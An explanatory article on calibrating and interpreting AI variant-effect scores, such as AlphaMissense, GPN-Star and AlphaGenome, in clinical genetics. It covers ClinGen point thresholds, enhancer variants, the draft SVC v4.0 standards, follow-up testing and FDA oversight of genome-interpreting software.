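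Four of the 13 tools in the 2022 study reached Strong evidence of harm: BayesDel, MutPred2, REVEL and VEST4. Bergquist and colleagues found that AlphaMissense, ESM-1b and VARITY could also reach it. These are the points for AlphaMissense, whose scores run from 0 to 1.

| AlphaMissense score | Points |
|---|---|
| 0.990 or higher | +4 (Strong) |
| 0.972 to 0.989 | +3 |
| 0.906 to 0.971 | +2 (Moderate) |
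| 0.792 to 0.905 | +1 (Supporting) |
| 0.170 to 0.791 | 0 |
| 0.100 to 0.169 | −1 |
| 0.071 to 0.099 | −2 |
| 0.070 or lower | −3 |

AlphaMissense's developers call a variant "likely pathogenic" if it scores above 0.564, but a score of 0.6 adds no points toward a clinical classification. A patient who looks up a variant could easily mistake this label for the clinical category of the same name, which requires at least six points.

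A model's own probability ratio is a poor guide to the odds of disease until someone has compared it with labelled variants. Users of Evo 2 and GPN-Star can see this from the protein language model ESM-1b, which also scores a variant by a difference between log probabilities. ESM-1b's developers proposed a threshold of −7.5, at which the model assigns the changed amino acid a probability about 1,800 times lower than that of the original. Bergquist and colleagues found that even one point of evidence requires a score of −10.7 or lower. Strong evidence requires −24, which no variant in their later test set reached.

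Some geneticists worried that the new rules would produce too much strong evidence, so Stenton and colleagues checked the genomes of 300 people with suspected rare diseases. The median number of rare missense variants in disease-associated genes was 75.5 per person, and the median number that reached Strong was only one. They recommend using the scores only in genes where missense variants are known to cause disease. Applying the same thresholds to all protein-coding genes increased the number of Strong variants about 2.6-fold, although nobody had calibrated the thresholds for the extra genes.

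### Why the points don't transfer to enhancers

The seven tools whose scores can count as Strong evidence all score missense variants. They don't include Evo 2, GPN-Star or AlphaGenome. If a laboratory calibrated GPN-Star on missense variants, the resulting thresholds may not hold for enhancer variants, even though the model scores both.

But the points depend on how often pathogenic and benign variants of the same class exceed a threshold. Suppose that, as in the earlier calibration example, 40% of pathogenic missense variants and 2% of benign ones exceed it. The ratio is 20, which counts as Strong evidence. Pathogenic enhancer variants may tend to have less extreme scores, so that only 10% exceed the threshold. If 2% of benign enhancer variants also exceed it, the ratio is 5, and the evidence is only Moderate. If 10% of the benign ones exceed it, perhaps because the enhancers are highly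 conserved, the ratio is 1, and exceeding the threshold provides no evidence that a variant is pathogenic. The missense data can't show which of these ratios is correct for enhancers.

The number of points a laboratory gives a prediction can change a diagnosis. Suppose a de novo variant in a well-studied enhancer has two points for being de novo and one for being rare. If the laboratory adds the single point that the 2015 rules allow for a prediction, the total is four and the variant is uncertain. If it uses the calibration for missense variants and adds four points, the total is seven and the variant is likely pathogenic, with an implied 95% probability of being pathogenic. If the score is uninformative in enhancers, the correct probability is 50%, based on the other three points alone.

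If a laboratory calibrated a score for enhancers directly using 20 labelled benign variants, even a perfect result would support only Moderate evidence. In a perfect result, every pathogenic variant exceeds the threshold and no benign one does. The measured likelihood ratio (sensitivity divided by false positive rate) is then infinite, but the true false positive rate could still be above zero. If none of *n* benign variants exceeds the threshold, the 95% upper limit on the false positive rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 13.9% for 20 variants. Dividing a sensitivity of 100% by 13.9% gives 7.2, so the laboratory could be reasonably confident only that the score multiplies the odds of pathogenicity by at least 7, well short of the 18.7 required for Strong evidence.

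| Evidence | Factor required | Benign variants needed, with none above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2.08 | 5 |
| Moderate | 4.33 | 12 |
| Strong | 18.7 | 55 |

A single false positive would raise the number of benign variants needed for Strong evidence from 55 to 87. If only 40% of the pathogenic variants exceeded the threshold, the laboratory would need 139 benign variants without a false positive. A lower prior also increases the number needed. For six points of evidence to raise a 4.41% prior to 90%, Strong evidence would have to multiply the odds by about 34, which would require about 100 benign variants even with perfect sensitivity.

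These numbers look achievable because promoters and untranslated regions already have thousands of benign labels between them, but labelled pathogenic variants are scarce. If a class has only five and all of them exceed the threshold, the sensitivity could still be as low as 55%, which would nearly halve the ratio. The labelled variants also have to resemble the ones the laboratory will score. Fifty-five common variants can't show how often a rare harmless variant gets a high score, and five pathogenic variants from one enhancer are weak evidence about other enhancers.

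ClinGen's researchers (Bergquist and colleagues) decided not to recommend thresholds for EVE, another missense predictor, for a similar reason. EVE appeared to reach Moderate evidence, but it had no scores for about half of the benign variants in the calibration set, and the genes it couldn't score had an unusual balance of pathogenic and benign variants. The few labelled enhancer variants are probably even less representative, so a calibration based on them should meet at least the same standard.

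### When one calibration covers every gene

Even with thousands of labels, a threshold that is right on average can be wrong for a particular gene. *Calibration of variant effect predictors on genome-wide data masks heterogeneous performance* tested ClinGen's calibrations of REVEL and BayesDel in 3,668 genes. Only about 10% of the score ranges within genes had enough labelled variants to check. In about 70% of those, the predictors made more errors than the calibration implied. The unchecked ranges may be better or worse, since genes with many labels are not typical.

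REVEL, for example, tends to give high scores to variants throughout *MSH2*, a gene linked to inherited bowel cancer, even when the variants are harmless. Chen and colleagues found that the genome-wide thresholds gave evidence in the right direction for only 53% of the labelled variants in *MSH2*, compared with 93% for thresholds designed for the gene. They fitted the gene-specific thresholds to labelled variants from the same gene, so 93% is probably somewhat optimistic, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

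Chen and colleagues could calibrate at least one predictor separately in 132 genes, or about 3% of those linked to disease, partly by using simpler methods where labels were scarce. ClinGen's method estimates the proportion of pathogenic variants around each score, which takes a lot of data. Platt scaling, an older method, assumes that the probability follows an S-shaped curve, which leaves only two numbers to estimate. In simulations, simple curves like this did best with few labels, but more flexible methods did better when there were many. The researchers accepted a method for a gene if its average error was no more than one point, which is still a factor of two in the odds.

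For the other genes, they grouped protein domains (the structural units of proteins) and pooled the labels within each group. They formed the groups by comparing the scores of all possible missense variants in each domain, which requires no labels. For example, variants in the collagen domains of *COL12A1* tend to score high and those in its fibronectin domains tend to score low, so the two went into different groups with different thresholds. On variants that expert panels had classified without using predictions, this approach did about as well overall as the genome-wide thresholds and was more accurate in 7 of 14 genes, so its benefit is less certain than that of calibrating a gene separately.

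Researchers could try to group enhancers in the same way, because GPN-Star scores every possible single-letter change. But they would still need labelled variants to turn each group's scores into points, and Chen and colleagues couldn't estimate a prior for groups with fewer than ten pathogenic variants. Researchers would also have to assume that enhancers with similar scores have similar proportions of harmful variants. Chen and colleagues could check the equivalent assumption for proteins because they had labels in most of their groups.

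### Splicing and other non-coding variants

For non-coding DNA, laboratories have detailed rules only for predictions about splicing. A variant in the two intron letters next to an exon can get up to eight points without a computational score, because changes there usually disrupt splicing. The points depend on the effect on the protein. If the cell skips an exon whose length is a multiple of three letters, the rest of the protein stays intact, and the effect may be mild. In a pilot of new draft standards, the expected totals for three such variants were 1, 7 and 11 points, ranging from uncertain to pathogenic.

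Elsewhere in an intron, the laboratory relies on a splicing predictor. Under ClinGen's 2023 guidance, a variant gains one point if its SpliceAI score is at least 0.2 and loses one point if the score is 0.1 or lower. An experiment on the patient's RNA can count for much more. AlphaGenome performs about as well as SpliceAI on splicing, but a laboratory can't apply the same cut-offs to both because their scores are on different scales.

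For variants in promoters, untranslated regions and enhancers, Durkie and colleagues refer laboratories to separate guidelines by Ellingford and colleagues (2022), which are based on the same ACMG/AMP criteria. Much of the evidence is harder to obtain in these regions. A laboratory can award points for a match between the patient's symptoms and a gene only if it knows which gene the enhancer controls, and it can't use the criteria that depend on changes to a protein. Family data, de novo status and laboratory experiments can still provide points, regardless of how well a model predicts the effects of enhancer variants.

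Under the 2015 rules, a computational prediction can add one point to an enhancer variant's total. Even one point assumes that the prediction roughly doubles the odds that the variant is pathogenic. GPN-Star's predictions may well do so, given its results on distal enhancers in OMIM and UK Biobank. But this is a judgement based on related evidence, and the laboratory should say so in its report. Zero points would be more defensible for a model that did little better than guessing on regulatory DNA.

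### Counting the same evidence twice

Adding points is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, given whether the variant is pathogenic. Suppose a laboratory gives a variant one point because GPN-Star scores it as damaging and another because all mammals have the same base at that position. Two points multiply the odds of pathogenicity by 4.3. But GPN-Star was trained on an alignment of those same mammals, so the second point may add almost no evidence, and the correct factor may be close to 2.1.

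ClinGen has rules for some overlaps of this kind. One criterion gives points to a variant in a mutation hotspot or an essential part of a protein, and conservation also helps to identify these regions. Stenton and colleagues therefore say that this criterion and a computational prediction can together contribute at most four points. Most predictors use similar data, so a laboratory must also choose one and apply it only once.

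Scores can also overlap with evidence from population frequency. If a tool uses a variant's frequency, the laboratory can't also award points for rarity. ClinGen's researchers declined to calibrate tools that rely heavily on frequency, partly because laboratories could then no longer use frequency as separate evidence. The same concern applies to AVI, which was trained to separate rare variants from common ones. If a laboratory counted a high AVI score, the variant's rarity and the conservation of its position as three pieces of evidence, it could be counting much of the same information three times.

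Overlaps can also be less obvious. AlphaGenome was trained on measurements of DNA accessibility in many tissues. If a laboratory awards one point because a variant lies in accessible DNA in the relevant tissue, and another because AlphaGenome predicts an effect there, the second point rests partly on the same kind of measurement as the first. A new experiment on the patient's variant avoids this overlap because it measures the effect of the changed letter, which AlphaGenome only predicts.

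A cap on the combined weight of two criteria limits double counting but doesn't measure how much they overlap. To measure that, researchers would need to compare how often both kinds of evidence occur together in known pathogenic and known benign variants. This takes even more labelled variants than calibrating a single score, because each combination of evidence needs enough variants of its own. For enhancers, the safest rule is to count only the best piece of conservation-based evidence.

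### The next version of the rules

ACMG, AMP, the College of American Pathologists and ClinGen are preparing a replacement for the 2015 rules, the Standards for Sequence Variant Classification version 4.0 (SVC v4.0). The developers of ELLA, a variant interpretation program, expected the standards in 2024 (ELLA's *Adapt to ACMG Sequence Variant Classification (SVC) 4.0*). The third phase of testing, which is open to any laboratory, began only on 14 July 2026, according to ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026). ASN's *ACMG AMP Variant Classification Standards Cheat Sheet* expected the final version in late 2026. ClinGen's test website labels the standards a draft and warns that its calculator "is not intended for clinical use".

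The draft replaces the old codes with points and divides the evidence into two main types: observations of people, such as affected patients and population frequencies, and predictive and functional data (ACMG, 2025). The laboratory follows decision trees from computational predictions to experimental results. ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, a technical description of the draft, shows that the points are added and capped at several levels. This should prevent some double counting, because a prediction and an experiment about the same molecular effect no longer count as unrelated evidence.

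Under the draft, according to ELLA's notes, the laboratory also chooses a missense predictor for each gene before assessing the variant, then reads the points from a calibration table. Absence from healthy populations no longer provides a point by itself, which removes one of the overlaps with AVI. The draft divides uncertain variants into low (0 to 1 point), middle (2 to 3) and high (4 to 5) groups. A missense variant with Strong computational evidence and no other evidence would be in the high group.

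A missense variant can also disrupt splicing, so under the draft the laboratory assesses both effects and uses whichever gives more evidence of harm. This avoids the larger problem of adding two predictions together, but it wrongly flags more harmless variants than either predictor would alone. If each predictor wrongly flags 5% of harmless variants and their errors are independent, the laboratory will wrongly flag nearly 10%. In July 2026, ClinGen changed how its calculator compares the two sets of points and added another cap on the splicing evidence, so this part of the draft was still changing.

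In March 2026, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues reported results from an earlier phase in *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*. An average of 26 curators, all with the same evidence, classified each of 30 variants. For 28 of the variants, more than 90% of the curators agreed on whether the variant was on the pathogenic side, uncertain or on the benign side. This agreement shows that the rules are fairly clear, but not that the classifications are correct.

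All 25 curators classified one missense variant, labelled "Predict data only", as likely pathogenic, with eight points. ClinGen's published calibrations give a missense score at most four points, so the rest probably came from other steps in the decision tree, such as comparisons with known variants nearby. An enhancer variant would seldom have known variants nearby for comparison.

A score of −1 point made another variant with the same label likely benign. All 26 curators reached that classification by following the draft, but 42% said they disagreed with it. Their doubts are understandable, since one negative point lowers a 10% prior only to about 5%. Under the current British guidelines, the variant would stay uncertain until a second piece of evidence supported the first. If the final standards allowed a single low score to make an enhancer variant likely benign, laboratories could dismiss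 a real cause of disease because a model had missed it. The standards should require calibration within the variant's class for negative points as well as positive ones.

### Should predictions play a central role?

Brandes argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Genetics* that the current guidelines are out of date. They were designed around the weak predictors of a decade ago and still treat predictions as secondary to other evidence. Brandes suggests it may be time for entirely new guidelines that give predictions "a more central role".

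The best argument for giving scores more weight is that other evidence often doesn't exist. Most rare variants have been seen in too few people for family studies or comparisons of patients with healthy people, whereas a model can score them all. Bergquist and colleagues, who work within the current system, also expect predictors to become more important. They answer the common objection that no predictor is reliable enough for a diagnosis on its own by pointing out that the same is true of all other evidence, except a high population frequency, which shows that a variant is harmless.

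In *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance*, Tejura, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified variants in 40 genes using only calibrated predictions and large laboratory experiments, with little information from patients. They moved 12,135 of 16,115 uncertain variants (75%) to the pathogenic or benign side, and put fewer than 1% of variants with known classifications on the wrong side. The error rate may be higher among uncertain variants, which tend to be harder to classify, and the 40 genes make up only about 1% of those linked to disease. The workflow also depends on laboratory experiments that haven't been done for most genes and nearly all enhancers.

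Besides the gaps in clinical databases, Brandes acknowledges that models that predict harm directly from sequence are likely to be "black boxes" that give users little guidance on when to trust them. Errors in a widely used model also affect many patients in the same way. One laboratory's misreading of a family history affects that family, but if a model is wrong about a type of enhancer, every laboratory that uses the model will make the same mistake.

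Predictions could also become harder to test if they play a central role in classification. Stenton and colleagues had to assume that computational tools hadn't played a major part in classifying the variants they used for calibration. If predictions decide more classifications, those classifications will enter ClinVar and become the labels for the next calibration. A model could then appear to improve only because laboratories had followed its predictions. Stenton and colleagues ask laboratories to report which tool and version they used, which would let researchers identify the affected labels.

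Chen and colleagues have shown one way to avoid this problem. ClinGen's expert panels record every piece of evidence behind a classification, so they could remove the predictions and keep only variants that could still be classified without them. In 16 genes with enough of these variants, the calibrated REVEL evidence agreed in direction with the classification for 83% to 100% of them. For missense variants in such genes, Brandes's case is persuasive, and a calibrated score deserves as much weight as other evidence of the same measured strength.

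The case for giving predictions a central role is much weaker for enhancers, where researchers have tested them least. New guidelines could reasonably let the weight of a score grow with the evidence for each class of variant, starting at no more than one point for enhancers. A laboratory could still use a high score to decide which enhancer variant to investigate first, because that requires only a useful ranking, not a known probability.

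## What should a clinician do with a high score on an uncertain variant?

A high score is a good reason to investigate an uncertain variant, but in a class with few labels it isn't a good reason to change a patient's care. If a geneticist uses a misleading score to choose which variant to study first, the laboratory loses some time and perhaps the cost of an experiment. If doctors base a patient's care on the same score, they may remove a woman's healthy breasts, or accept the wrong diagnosis for a child and stop looking for the right one.

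Couples planning a pregnancy can face irreversible choices too. *RNA‐Seq of Cultured Peripheral Blood Lymphocytes Improves Identification of Cryptic Splicing Defects* lists prenatal testing, embryo testing and donor eggs or sperm among the options for people with a rare disorder in the family. A couple who tested for the wrong variant could reject healthy embryos and still have an affected child.

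How sure a doctor needs to be depends on the treatment. Acting on a suspected cause makes sense when

p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm

A treatment is worth trying if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. Both depend on p, the probability that the variant is the cause, because the patient benefits if it is and is harmed if it isn't. If a vitamin could help twenty times as much as it could hurt, it is worth trying when p is above about 5%. If the harm of preventive surgery is half its benefit, p has to be above a third. For most enhancer variants, nobody knows p well enough to compare it with either threshold. A doctor may still have good reasons to try the vitamin, but they should come from the patient's symptoms. The 2015 ACMG/AMP guidelines advise against basing clinical decisions on a variant of uncertain significance.

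### How many false alarms to expect

If a person has 4.5 million variants and a score threshold wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, the result is about 4,500 false alarms. A laboratory can shorten the list by discarding common variants, keeping only those near genes that fit the symptoms, or using the parents' DNA to find de novo variants. The table assumes that 100,000 of the variants are rare, that 1% of those lie near a gene that fits the symptoms, and that the person has 80 de novo variants.

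| Variants considered | Number | False alarms at a 1% error rate | False alarms at a 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,500,000 | 45,000 | 4,500 |
| Rare | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Rare and near a gene that fits | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| De novo, anywhere in the genome | 80 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

A flagged de novo variant deserves attention mainly because comparison with the parents' DNA has already ruled out nearly all the other candidates. The table also overstates how much discarding common variants helps. Google DeepMind trained AVI to separate rare variants from common ones, so its false alarms will be concentrated among the rare variants that remain.

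An AVI score of 30 marks the top 0.1% of possible single-letter changes. Fewer than 0.1% of a person's inherited variants should score that high, because most have survived many generations of natural selection. De novo variants have faced almost no selection, so they are closer to a random sample of all possible changes. If they were a truly random sample, about 8% of children with 80 de novo variants would have at least one scoring above 30, and 55% would have at least one above 20, the threshold for the top 1%. These percentages would apply to healthy children too, so a clinician would often find a de novo variant in the top 1% even in a healthy child.

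### From a score to a diagnosis in *DNM1*

The *DNM1* variant mentioned earlier shows how a high score can lead to a diagnosis. Kahn (2026) describes the case in *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion*. Laura Covill and Anne O'Donnell-Luria of the Broad Institute were re-examining unsolved cases with the GREGoR Consortium, which studies unexplained rare genetic disorders. One patient had epileptic encephalopathy, a severe epilepsy that also impairs brain function. RNA sequencing of the patient's blood had been inconclusive.

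Covill describes a two-step method in *一口气算完90亿种DNA变化，谷歌用AI破解罕见病* (2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经. The researchers first use AVI scores to narrow millions of variants to a shortlist, then use the Atlas to look at the predicted effects of individual variants.

In this patient, the scores pointed to a variant in *DNM1*, a gene that brain cells need to signal to each other. Splicing accounted for 69% of the variant's score. AlphaGenome predicted that the variant creates a false splice site in a version of the gene's RNA found only in the brain, and that this would add 13 amino acids to the protein. Blood cells make very little of that part of the RNA, so the earlier blood test had little chance of detecting the error.

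The predicted damage also fits what geneticists know about the gene. Thirteen amino acids take 39 letters, a multiple of three, so the cell would still read the rest of the gene correctly. *Clinical, Radiological, and Genetic Characterization of a Patient* describes a recessive form of *DNM1* disease in which both copies of the gene have lost their function, which suggests that people can usually tolerate losing one. In the more familiar dominant form, where one faulty copy is enough to cause disease, an altered protein is therefore a more plausible cause than a missing one.

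To test the prediction, the researchers made 796 variants across a stretch of 265 letters, which is about every possible single-letter change there. They then measured which splice sites five cell lines used. The experiment confirmed the prediction and, according to Google DeepMind, also found nearby variants with similar effects, which could help future patients who carry one of them. The patient's variant is now classified as likely pathogenic. Google DeepMind describes the case as solved, although "likely pathogenic" still allows up to a 10% chance that the variant is harmless.

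Older tools did almost as well in this experiment. Switzerland Omics reports an AUPRC of 0.943 for AlphaGenome's splicing score, 0.940 for SpliceAI and 0.939 for Pangolin. A laboratory that had searched the whole genome with SpliceAI might have found the variant too. The case also involves splicing, which the models predict relatively well. Žiga Avsec of Google DeepMind told reporters that AlphaGenome works well for variants that affect splicing or promoters but can miss others, particularly in enhancers.

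One solved case doesn't show how often AVI helps. Neither Kahn nor Google DeepMind says how many unsolved cases the team searched, so we can't calculate a success rate. The Broad Institute similarly reports that a clinician in Barcelona used popEVE in several diagnoses, without saying how many patients' variants he checked.

In cases that GREGoR had already solved, AVI placed the known cause among a patient's top 50 candidates 29.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for CADD. A laboratory that reviewed 50 candidates for each of these patients would review about 170 variants per diagnosis with AVI and 400 with CADD. AVI would greatly reduce the work per diagnosis, but a geneticist who stopped at 50 would still miss about seven in ten causes. The success rate is probably lower in unsolved cases, because the solved cases are those in which existing methods could recognise the cause.

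### Testing RNA

RNA sequencing is often the best next step when a model predicts a change in splicing or gene activity. It can reveal abnormal splicing, unusually low output from a gene, or one copy of a gene producing much less RNA than the other. The review *From Single Cells to Diagnosis* reports that adding RNA sequencing of blood or skin cells increases diagnoses by 7% to 17% in mixed groups of patients. The test is more useful when a laboratory already suspects a particular variant. In *Clinical applications of and molecular insights from RNA sequencing*, it confirmed or excluded a diagnosis in 69% of such cases.

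The main difficulty with RNA testing is getting the right tissue. Skin fibroblasts, which doctors can obtain with a small biopsy, express 60% to 72% of the genes behind single-gene disorders, and over 90% of mitochondrial disease genes, well enough to test. But many genes behind rare neurological disorders are active mainly in the brain, and *Utility of Targeted RNA Analysis in Neurogenetic Disorders* warns that splicing in blood may not match splicing in nervous tissue. A muscle biopsy is more invasive than a blood sample, but it can be worthwhile. Sequencing muscle RNA identified the cause in about 35% of patients with suspected inherited muscle disease when exome sequencing had not found it.

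A normal result in blood therefore doesn't show that a variant is harmless. *Translating transcriptomics analysis into diagnostic workflows* describes a patient with developmental delay, progressive stiffness and kidney failure whose blood RNA gave no diagnosis. In the patient's fibroblasts, 26 histone genes (which encode proteins that package DNA) had abnormal activity. That pattern led the researchers to two variants in *RNU7-1*, a gene that makes a small RNA and no protein. With help from a separate test of the patient's immune response, they could classify both variants as likely pathogenic.

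Even when doctors can't sample the affected tissue, measuring RNA in another tissue can work better than prediction. *Aberrant gene expression prediction across human tissues* used tissue samples from people who had died, so the researchers could compare fibroblasts with organs such as the brain and heart. They ranked genes by how abnormal their activity was in fibroblasts, then checked which had abnormally low activity in the other tissues. The average precision was 20.1%, compared with 10.1% for AbExp, a model that predicts from DNA. Newer models may do better than AbExp, but 20.1% is low enough that an abnormal result in fibroblasts needs support from other evidence.

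RNA sequencing is least helpful for an enhancer that was active only in the embryo, because the effect may not appear in any sample from a living child. If the test does find low activity in a gene, the cause could be another variant on the same copy of the gene rather than the high-scoring one.

### Testing relatives

Testing both parents is usually simpler than testing RNA and can quickly change how plausible a variant looks as the cause of disease. If a single faulty copy of a gene is enough to cause a severe childhood disorder, and almost everyone with a faulty copy becomes ill, a variant inherited from a healthy parent is unlikely to be the cause.

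A variant inherited from a healthy parent can still cause disease. *DNM1 encephalopathy* (von Spiczak, Helbig and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 21 patients and found de novo variants in 19. The other two were siblings who had inherited the same variant from a parent with mosaicism, meaning that only some of the parent's cells carried it. A parent like this can be healthy and still have a second affected child. In a recessive disorder, both parents are normally healthy carriers, so finding a variant in one of them doesn't count against it.

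More distant relatives can help if several people in the family are ill. Under dominant inheritance, each additional affected relative who could have inherited either copy of the region has a one-in-two chance of carrying a harmless variant, so the chance that five such relatives all carry it is 1 in 32. But relatives share long stretches of DNA, so the variant with the highest score may only be in the same stretch as the true cause. This is a particular problem for non-coding variants, because a shared stretch can contain many of them.

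Family testing isn't possible for some adopted patients or those whose parents have died. It also can't identify the cause among a child's de novo variants, because the parents carry none of them.

### Finding other patients

A second patient with the same variant and the same unusual symptoms can be strong evidence. Laboratories can search for one in ClinVar, research collections and services that connect doctors who have similar cases, but for severe neurological disorders they often find nobody else with the variant.

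Finding the same de novo variant in another child with the same disorder is more persuasive if the laboratory chose the variant before searching. Each child has about 60 de novo variants, out of 9 billion possible changes. If the laboratory picks one variant and searches for it among the de novo variants of 10,000 other children with the disorder, the probability of a match by chance is about 1 in 15,000. If it instead compares all the children's de novo variants with each other, it should expect about 20 chance matches. The real number would be higher, because some changes arise much more often than others. A high score can help if the laboratory uses it to choose the variant before the search.

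### Testing the variant in cells

If the right tissue can't be obtained, researchers can test the variant in cells that resemble that tissue. They can use a reporter assay, or edit the variant into the cells' own DNA and measure the target gene's RNA.

The experiment should include variants that are expected to be harmless. Otherwise, a 20% fall in activity is hard to interpret, because many harmless changes might cause the same fall. The *DNM1* screen addressed this by testing almost every neighbouring change. Few clinical laboratories can do this for one patient, so most may have to find a research group willing to spend months on it. For many enhancers, nobody knows which cells to use or which gene to measure, so a well-designed assay isn't yet possible.

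### Low scores and disagreements

How much a low score counts against a variant depends on the model's sensitivity, the share of pathogenic variants that it flags. Suppose a model flags 5% of harmless variants, and a variant has a 10% chance of being pathogenic before anyone looks at the score. If the model flags 80% of pathogenic variants, a low score reduces that chance to 2.3%. If it flags only 20%, the chance falls only to 8.6%. For enhancers, nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, so a low score isn't enough to rule out a variant that the symptoms and family history point to.

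A model may be unable to detect some causes. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind's paper acknowledges that AlphaGenome has gaps in its training data and a limited ability to capture indirect effects, in which a variant changes the level of one regulatory protein and that protein then affects other genes.

A missing score is different from a low score. Google DeepMind scored more than 100 million insertions and deletions found in population databases, but a child's new insertion may not be among them. If the laboratory's software treats a missing score as zero, the insertion will drop to the bottom of the list. Laboratories should show variants without scores separately and review them by hand.

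When two models disagree about a variant, the reason can be more useful than an average of their scores. If GPN-Star gives an enhancer variant an extreme score and AlphaGenome predicts no effect, the enhancer may be active in a tissue that AlphaGenome's training data didn't cover, and the next step is to look for that tissue. If only AlphaGenome predicts an effect, the variant may create a new binding site in DNA that evolution never conserved, which an experiment on the predicted site can test, or it may change a gene's activity harmlessly.

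When models disagree about a variant, taking the highest score is a poor solution because it adds false alarms. A majority vote is little better when the models share the same errors.

### What to put in the report

Doctors learn very little from the phrase "uncertain significance". In *Parlez-vous VUS?*, Cooper (2015) called it a "nebulous description" that reflects geneticists' inability to put even rough numbers on the risk from many variants. Adding a bare model score can make this worse, because doctors may mistake the precise number for the missing probability.

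A laboratory could explain in its report what the model predicted and how much the prediction affected the classification. For example, it could write: "This variant lies in a possible enhancer of a gene linked to heart disease. AlphaGenome predicts that the variant lowers the gene's activity in heart muscle. We know of no reliable calibration for variants of this kind, so we gave the prediction no weight in our classification. Measuring the gene's RNA in heart tissue could test the prediction." The report should also record the model's version and warn the doctor not to base treatment on the variant.

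Laboratories shouldn't report every high-scoring variant. A list of 100 would not help most doctors and would alarm many patients. It makes more sense to report an uncertain non-coding variant when it plausibly affects a gene that fits the symptoms and there is a realistic way to follow it up. Laboratories can keep the rest on file.

### When to look again

The *DNM1* diagnosis came from reanalysing existing data. Reanalysis can succeed for reasons unrelated to better models, such as a new link between a gene and a disease. A laboratory that set aside an *RNU4-2* insertion before researchers linked the gene to disease could now recognise it without any DNA model.

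It is reasonable to review the variant every year or two, and sooner if the patient develops new symptoms or the parents are planning another pregnancy. The laboratory and the doctor should agree on who will start the review, because each may otherwise assume the other will do it. Families should know that most reclassified variants turn out to be harmless.

A new model can also change a variant's score without any new information about the patient. If an update moves a variant from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, the laboratory should replace the old score with the new one and not count both. It should also check whether the new version has done better on that class of variant, because otherwise the new score may be no more accurate than the old one.

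### Relying too much on software

Doctors sometimes accept a wrong suggestion from software that they would have rejected on their own. Researchers have studied this automation bias in fields such as radiology, but they know much less about how often geneticists accept wrong variant scores. The risk is probably greater for non-coding variants, because geneticists have less independent knowledge to check the score against. A fluent written explanation, like the ones EVEE produces, could make a wrong score more convincing.

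Formal rules can have a similar effect. In the pilot of the draft classification standards, curators called a variant likely benign based on one negative point, although many of them disagreed with the result. A prediction could reach a patient's report in the same way, despite the doubts of the people who wrote the report. The curators were testing the rules as instructed, so the pilot isn't evidence that they trusted the software too much.

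A geneticist can ask for a shortlist of genes before seeing any scores, and can also require a reason other than the score before ordering an invasive test. Avsec is similarly cautious about the Atlas. He thinks its predictions are good enough to "point us in the right direction" but shouldn't be treated as "the universal truth".

Laboratories could also test whether their staff rely too much on the scores. They could give staff solved cases, replace some of the scores with misleading ones, and compare the classifications with those of colleagues who saw no scores. If the misleading scores changed many of the classifications, staff would be relying on scores too much.

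## What do regulators require of software that interprets genomes?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regards software that searches a patient's DNA for disease-causing variants as a medical device. A laboratory that builds similar software into its own test can often avoid FDA review, because a federal court ruled in 2025 that such tests are services rather than products. Either way, a score for an enhancer variant can appear in a patient's report without any regulator having checked its accuracy.

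### When is software a medical device?

In 2016 Congress exempted some software for health professionals from the law on medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exemption. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one that FDA had issued about three weeks earlier. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

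1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as a DNA sequencer.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease, or makes recommendations about them.
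4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that interprets a genome fails the first criterion. A sequencer detects fluorescent signals from tagged DNA, and software converts them into letters. FDA calls the resulting sequence a "pattern", its term for repeated or sequential measurements. It also applies the term to a variant call format (VCF) file, the standard list of places where a patient's DNA differs from the reference. The file still counts as a pattern after a laboratory filters it to variants linked to disease. Any software that analyses such a file to judge the variants' clinical relevance therefore remains a device.

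Whether FDA treats software as a device can depend more on the type of input than on the type of advice. FDA's examples of software that is not a device include a program that lists the approved drugs for one mutation, which a doctor enters from an FDA-authorised lung cancer test, provided the doctor can review the basis for the list. A program that reads a patient's whole VCF file and recommends approved drugs is a device. A program that used GPN-Star to rank a child's 80 de novo variants would be closer to the one that reads the VCF file.

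The case is less clear when a geneticist types a single variant into a website. The FDA treats one clinically meaningful result as medical information rather than a pattern. But it also expects "well-understood and accepted sources" to support the information's relevance to the patient's care, and a developer would struggle to find such sources for an unclassified enhancer variant.

FDA makes a similar distinction in an example about heart disease. It doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the program also uses genomic variants without "established relevance to the diagnostic recommendation", FDA treats it as a device and a focus of oversight. A high AVI score probably wouldn't establish that relevance for an unclassified variant upstream of *LDLR*,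 the cholesterol gene.

Lawyers disagree about how much the 2026 guidance loosened the rules. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the 2022 version treated any program that gave a risk score for a specific disease as a device. FDA now chooses not to enforce its device rules for some of these programs, though it can change its mind. The law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the changes are not a fundamental shift towards deregulation. Covington's reading fits software that interprets genomes better, because in its examples FDA does not extend the new leniency to programs that rely on poorly understood genomic data.

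The four criteria are law, but the guidance isn't binding, so a court could reject FDA's view that a VCF file is a pattern. FDA's authority also depends on what a developer intends the software to do, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026). Evo 2 is not a medical device when a biologist uses it to study evolution, but a company could make it part of one by selling hospitals a program that uses it to find the cause of a child's illness.

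Only some devices need FDA's permission before sale, and the agency chooses where to enforce its rules, so software can be classed as a device without FDA having tested it.

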